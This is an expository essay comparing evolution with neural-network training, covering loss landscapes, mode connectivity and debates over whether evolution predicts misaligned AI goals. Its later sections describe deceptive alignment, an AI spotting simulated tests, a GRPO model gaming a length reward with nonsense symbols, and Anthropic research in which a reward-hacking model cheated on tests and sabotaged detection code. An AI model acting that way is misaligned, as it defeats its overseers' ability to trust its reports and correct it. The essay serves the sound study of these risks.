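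Most of this movement appears to be drift. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model by both methods and got similar accuracy on four tasks. They argue that most directions in parameter space hardly affect performance on the task, so the evolution strategy takes a random walk along them. The expected squared distance of this walk is α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N here the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. A population drifting along a neutral network likewise changes many genes without changing its fitness.

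Researchers disagree about whether this drift causes the forgetting. After Hoy and colleagues trained their model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead attributes the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and reports that models largely keep their other abilities under suitable training settings. Both studies that found forgetting used only 200 training examples per task, which fits this explanation.

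Mutation can therefore compete with gradient descent on some tasks, even in billions of dimensions. But all these models had already gained their general abilities through gradient descent, and the experiments do not show that mutation could have produced those abilities.

### From local minima to saddle points

In the 1990s many researchers feared that gradient descent would trap large networks in poor local minima, the counterpart of Wright's low peaks. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that saddle points were the real obstacle.

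Their argument refines Fisher's, which gave every direction an equal chance of leading up or down. Physicists studying random surfaces in many dimensions had found that the chance depends on height, with many directions leading down from a flat point with high loss and nearly all leading up from one with low loss. Even a small chance of each direction leading down makes high minima rare. If each of 1,000 directions independently had a 1% chance of leading down, only about 1 flat point in 23,000 would be a minimum. Nearly all the minima on such surfaces therefore have a loss close to the lowest possible.

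Dauphin and colleagues tested this on small networks that classified shrunken images. They searched for flat points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddle points as well as minima. The higher the loss at a flat point, the larger the share of directions that led down. This supports the theory, but only for small networks and the flat points the search found.

A saddle point can still delay training, because the slope near it is slight and gradient descent takes tiny steps there. If each step increases the distance from the saddle by 0.1%, moving 1,000 times further away takes about 6,900 steps. During the delay, training can appear to have reached a minimum.

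### Paths between trained networks

Two training runs that start from different random parameters end at different places, and for years researchers pictured these as separate basins. In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues, and independently Felix Draxler and colleagues, reported curved paths of low loss between them, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. Loss usually rises steeply along the straight line between two such networks, but a curved path can avoid this barrier, much as a population can avoid a fitness valley by following a ridge.

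The straight line often fails because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, all of which give the same output if each neuron keeps its connections. Two networks may compute nearly the same thing with their neurons in different orders, so averaging their parameters mixes unrelated neurons.

The evidence from 2018 was weaker than it seemed. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues report that, because of a bug in Garipov's training script, the paths joined only networks already close together. They also ran Draxler's method four times on image classifiers with ten categories. The highest loss along each path was between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and 2.3 for one that guesses at random.

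Their method moves one network towards another a layer at a time. After each small move, it rescales the layer so that its parameters stay as spread out as before, then briefly trains the network to bring the loss back down. This produced low-loss paths for every type of image classifier they tried, including several newer designs. For three of the designs, they repeated this with at least ten pairs of networks, and the training loss always stayed below 0.1. They suggest that all networks of a given design trained by gradient descent may belong to one connected region, but nobody has proved this. Along some paths, the networks in between had a higher loss on new images even though their training loss stayed low.

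In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the method to models that generate pictures of flowers and small models that match pictures to captions. They joined one pair of each kind.

How isolated the solutions are also depends on the training method. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares two ways of training four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits. The first, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen images at a time, here 64. The random choice adds noise, much as the random sampling of genes causes drift. The second, a quasi-Newton method, uses all the images and also estimates the curvature of the surface. Yu and Morozov then searched for low paths between 300 random pairs from each set of solutions.

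In three of the four kinds of network, the barriers between solutions were lower for stochastic gradient descent than for the quasi-Newton method. The quasi-Newton method reached a lower training loss, but in those three kinds of network its solutions did worse on new images after enough training. A search can miss a low path, so the true barriers may be lower than the measured ones. Even so, the two methods ended in differently connected parts of the same surface. We therefore cannot say whether a network's minima are connected without specifying the method used to find them.

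### Equal loss, different behaviour

Networks with the same loss can rely on different features of their data. If every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass, a network can identify cows by their shape or by the grass, and its training loss may be equally low either way. But a network that relies on shape will respond differently to a photograph of a cow on a beach than one that relies on grass.

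In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues studied how such networks connect. They treated two networks as working alike if the same changes to an image, such as a new background, leave both networks' outputs unchanged. Their experiments suggest that if a straight line between two networks crosses a barrier, even after allowing for the order of the neurons, the networks rely on different cues. A curved path of low loss can still join such networks. They also found ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network relying on a misleading cue.

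The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that two networks are alike. Hoy and colleagues found no barrier on the straight line between their two fine-tuned models, but only one had lost general knowledge. So the loss alone cannot show whether training has preserved a network's general knowledge. Similarly, two organisms on the same neutral network are equally fit in their present environment but may respond differently to a new one.

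### Where the two processes differ

A parameter can change by any amount, however small, whereas a mutation replaces one DNA letter with another, with no intermediate step. This matters for Whitelam's result because, on a smooth slope, half of all sufficiently small mutations are improvements, so the algorithm nearly always has something to select. In real genes, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and a single one can disable an enzyme. However, the frequencies of gene variants in a large population change almost continuously, so gradient ascent describes a population's average better than it describes a single line of descent.

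Gradient descent also uses much more information per step than natural selection does. One calculation gives the effect of a small change in each parameter, and training then adjusts them all together. An organism's number of offspring reflects all its genes, so a harmful variant can spread because it sits beside a useful one. Whitelam's slowdown factor measures part of this disadvantage, but only for an asexual line with one parent.

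Ordinary training has no counterpart to sexual recombination. A population contains many genotypes, and recombination can bring together useful variants that arose in different individuals or break up combinations that work. This is possible because the same gene sits at the same place in every member of a species. Separately trained networks have no such common order, so developers who want to combine them usually have to match up their neurons first. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents a way to do this for several networks at once, as well as an evolutionary search for good combinations of fine-tuned models. But merging is an optional step after training, while a sexual species recombines its genes every generation.

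A population's many members may also change which features of a landscape matter. In a biological model by Paula García-Galindo and Sebastian Ahnert, the size of neutral networks helped determine how well a population coped with alternating environments. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, ran a similar test on neural networks, alternating them between two tasks in 9,720 training runs. Disagreement between the tasks explained 94% of the variation in how close the networks came to mastering both, while the size of the region of parameters that solved each task explained about 0.01%. Skriloff suggests that a population samples many points of a neutral network at once while a training run occupies only one, but has not yet tested this.

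Finally, developers choose the loss and can revise it, whereas in nature nobody decides what counts as fitness or corrects it when organisms succeed in an unwelcome way. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers by rewarding it for matching the length of the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsense symbols of about the right length, which earned a high reward. A large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not produce nonsense even without the penalty. In being open to revision, training is closer to breeding, where a breeder such as William Muir can select hens by the output of a whole cage and change the criterion if the birds start to peck one another.

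## Does evolution's record tell us what goals a trained AI will have?

Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, but few people make spreading their genes an aim in life. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that an AI may not want what its developers trained it for. Their evolution argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for genetic fitness.
2. It did so partly by producing brains that pursue goals, such as food, sex, status and company.
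3. In our ancestors' environment these goals correlated with fitness, but none of them was fitness itself.
4. When conditions changed, the correlation weakened. Contraception, for example, lets people have sex without having children.
5. Training likewise selects an AI for its behaviour, so the AI may end up pursuing something that only correlated with a good score, and may act against its developers' wishes when conditions change.

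Researchers had compared AI with human evolution for years before Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Plants mostly carry out responses that selection has tuned, whereas humans make plans. Similarly, a neural network might follow learned rules of thumb or search for actions that serve a goal. Developers choose the score used in training but cannot directly set such a goal.

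Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when search is worth having. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different response, and training can do a total amount of work P. Part of this, f(x), goes into building a mind that does an amount x of searching whenever a situation arises. The rest goes into tuning the response to each situation in advance. The work that benefits any one situation is then

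(P − f(x)) / N + x.

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, if each unit of search takes ten units to build, search is worth building once there are more than ten kinds of situation. They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it suggests why varied environments would favour minds that plan.

A mind shaped by evolution might pursue correlates of fitness because they are easier to act on than fitness itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives the child a reason to avoid the injury without that calculation. Similarly, a network might do better in training with a goal that is easy to act on and usually earns a high score.

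Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In chapter 4, they argue that the link between an AI's training and its eventual goals is too complicated for anyone to predict with current knowledge. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of our taste for sweet and fatty foods, which led our ancestors to eat healthily but stopped doing so once technology gave us Oreos and Doritos. He expects that the helpfulness of today's AIs probably won't last either.

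Besides drawing on evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that developers will find some mismatches hard to notice or repair, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs. They need these premises to get from a warning to a prediction of disaster.

### Equal height, different goals

The fitness landscape helps explain step 5, because a design's height represents only how well it scores. Suppose developers train an agent to find doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things both succeed in every training maze, so they have the same height. In new mazes where the doors are blue and some other object is red, only the door-seeker succeeds.

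Training sometimes fails to separate two goals even when the data contains enough information to distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that is the only way to turn on a lamp, which lights ten seconds after each press. The agent is rewarded when the lamp lights, so the timing shows that the reward is for the light rather than the press. But an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will both press as often as they can, so training based only on behaviour cannot favour one over the other.

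A good score therefore does not establish what goal a system is pursuing. Hubinger and colleagues go on to argue that most high-scoring planners will have the wrong goal, since many wrong goals fit the training data as well as the right one. Their argument relies on the number of possible designs and leaves out which of them training is likely to find. *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, describes a case where training found the right design. Researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. They examined the network and found that it had learned a real method of addition, although countless other rules would have fitted the training sums.

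### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares separately claimed that AI capabilities will at some point improve suddenly across many fields while the methods that kept AIs aligned, or acting as their developers intend, stop working. He called this the sharp left turn. The claim also draws on human history, since human abilities grew very quickly while our genes changed very little. But the evolution argument does not depend on how fast abilities grow, because an AI could have the right or wrong goals whether it improved slowly or suddenly.

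In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the rapid growth in human capabilities to culture. He estimates that a brain makes over a billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If people then passed on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers do not discard billions of steps of learning before each update, so Pope does not expect a similar jump in AI. Progress could still speed up sharply if AIs did AI research, but that would be a different process, which human evolution does not help us predict.

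### Did evolution train human minds?

Pope makes a related objection to the evolution argument itself. Selection changes the genome, the genome builds a brain with certain innate rewards, and the brain then learns its values from experience. Each generation starts this learning from scratch, so a modern person is a new mind trained in a city, rather than one trained on the savannah and then moved there. Any difference in behavior between ancient and modern humans is therefore a difference between two training runs, and does not show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

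Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues, according to a summary of the post, that evolution could not select against a desire for ice cream in our ancestors because they had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalize an AI for behaviour they do not want.

Pope's objection holds for brains but works less well for genomes. Selection tuned our innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, in one environment, and they now have different effects in another. This is more like a developer designing a reward and leaving a system to learn from it than like a trained network being given new data. In a 2023 discussion, *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution might become the better analogy if future AIs do a lot of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that itself learns.

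The pessimist in Davis's dialogue concedes that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but says, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw". The moral is that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. One example is enough to show that this is possible, whatever the mechanism. The optimist accepts this and disputes only whether people can predict which goals a given kind of training will produce.

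The pessimist and the optimist also disagree about how closely an AI's goals must match ours. The pessimist supposes that a survivable future might require specifying 100 bits of information about the AI's goals. If so, a random choice of goals would have about 1 chance in 10³⁰ of being good enough. The optimist thinks an approximate match might be enough. Human evolution is not evidence about how close the match must be for things to go well.

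Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences between evolution and AI training make a kind AI less likely. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, points out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and must produce an entire brain, so selection favours simple solutions. Our ancestors needed others to trust them, and real friendliness may have been simpler to build than a full set of rules for when to fake it. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, so a network can store a huge number of friendly conversational patterns without being friendly. Another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, suggests that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone else is hurt. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain to use this way.

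Hubinger and colleagues think a small genome may also favour brains that plan, because a search procedure is more compact than the long list of responses it replaces. Developers set a network's parameters directly through training rather than through a genome, which removes this reason for a planner to arise. This difference may therefore make an AI with goals of its own less likely, as well as one with humanlike kindness. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of the effect's strength.

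### Was fitness the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala rejects the first step of the argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Sotala imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and wants lighter ones. The light variant of a colour gene starts at 60% of the gene's copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies reproduce, along with three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light variant rises to 67.5%. Each original light copy leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark one leaves 32.5.

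Those two numbers are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder was selecting for lightness, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala thinks that selection in nature also favours particular traits, and that the favoured trait keeps changing. For example, bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote will spread as long as their rivals lack the antidote. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, so making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

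On this view, humans still want what selection shaped them to want, including sex, children and many other things that compete for their attention. People limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people of Bolivia, anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children. If humans have kept the goals that selection gave them, evolution may be weak evidence that AIs will keep the goals that training gives them.

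A reader who defended the evolution argument agreed with most of these facts, but replied that the argument does not require old desires to vanish, because the same desires can have different effects in a new environment. It does not require a fixed target either. When a program learns Go by playing other programs, a tactic may stop working once opponents can defend against it, but training rewards winning throughout. The defender also noted that natural selection favours dark or light moths depending on which survive better, so survival and reproduction are closer to the target than colour is.

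Sotala then accepted a weaker version of the argument, that if an AI learns to carry out a goal in one context, we have no particular reason to expect it to do so in a sufficiently different one. But he rejected the stronger version, that evolution gives us good reason to expect the AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable. Human history supports the weaker claim but is mixed evidence for the stronger one, since birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries but most people still want children.

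### Would breeding be a better comparison?

Some critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding. A breeder chooses which traits to select and where the animals live, watches how they turn out and corrects the method. According to an essay published by Human Progress, blind selection tends to produce selfishness, whereas breeders selected so ruthlessly against aggression that most dogs are friendly. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly asks why an AI that natural selection did not shape would want to dominate us. However, an AI such as the agent that looked for red things can have the wrong goal without being selfish or wanting to dominate anyone.

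The philosopher William MacAskill listed several advantages AI developers have over evolution. They can observe an AI in many environments, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape its responses in detail, look inside the network for signs of what it has learned, and train against a general desire for power.

Davis's pessimist replies with cases of breeding gone wrong. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less. Selecting insects for small populations produced cannibals that ate larvae, rather than insects that bred less. The optimist answers that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what the selection rewards. William Muir's experiment supports this answer, because he bred from the most productive cages instead and got gentler hens. The optimist adds that training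 allows much closer supervision than natural selection does. Natural selection depends only on how many copies a gene leaves, whereas developers can train a language model on billions of examples of what its output should be.

But a breeder can correct only the faults that show. Hubinger and colleagues warn of deceptive alignment, in which a capable AI with the wrong goal behaves well during training because doing so serves that goal. Other defenders of the evolution argument point out that nobody can safely test what an AI would do if it really could take control. The AI might recognize that a simulated opportunity was not real, and giving it real control would defeat the purpose of testing it first. Dogs were never able to take control, so their friendliness is little help in predicting what an AI would do if it could.

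### Experiments on language models

By 2026 some critics wanted to drop the analogy altogether. They argued that experiments on AIs should be better evidence of how training generalizes than evolution is, just as facts about a particular war are a better guide to its casualties than the average of all past wars. Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provide such evidence.

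In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. The researchers gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, such as by ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reward on real tasks from Anthropic's training where such cheating was possible.

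The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently.

The researchers also changed a line in the model's training instructions so that cheating counted as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The same rewarded behaviour therefore generalized differently depending on how the instructions described it.

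This result supports the evolution argument, because a high score did not determine how the model would behave elsewhere. It also supports the argument's critics, because developers removed most of the harm with a small change that natural selection could not have made. The 12% figure does not measure how often ordinary training causes sabotage, since the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it.

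*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved the model's score on the test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test would have underestimated the problem, much as a developer who used only red doors would have misjudged the red-seeker. This result favours the evolution argument.

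The researchers had more success when they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma, the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, and the benefits did carry over to the audits. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. These results support the critics, since they show that developers can find training whose effects extend well beyond its examples. They are stronger evidence that developers can influence how a model generalizes than that they can predict it, because the researchers still needed the audits to tell which kinds of training had worked.
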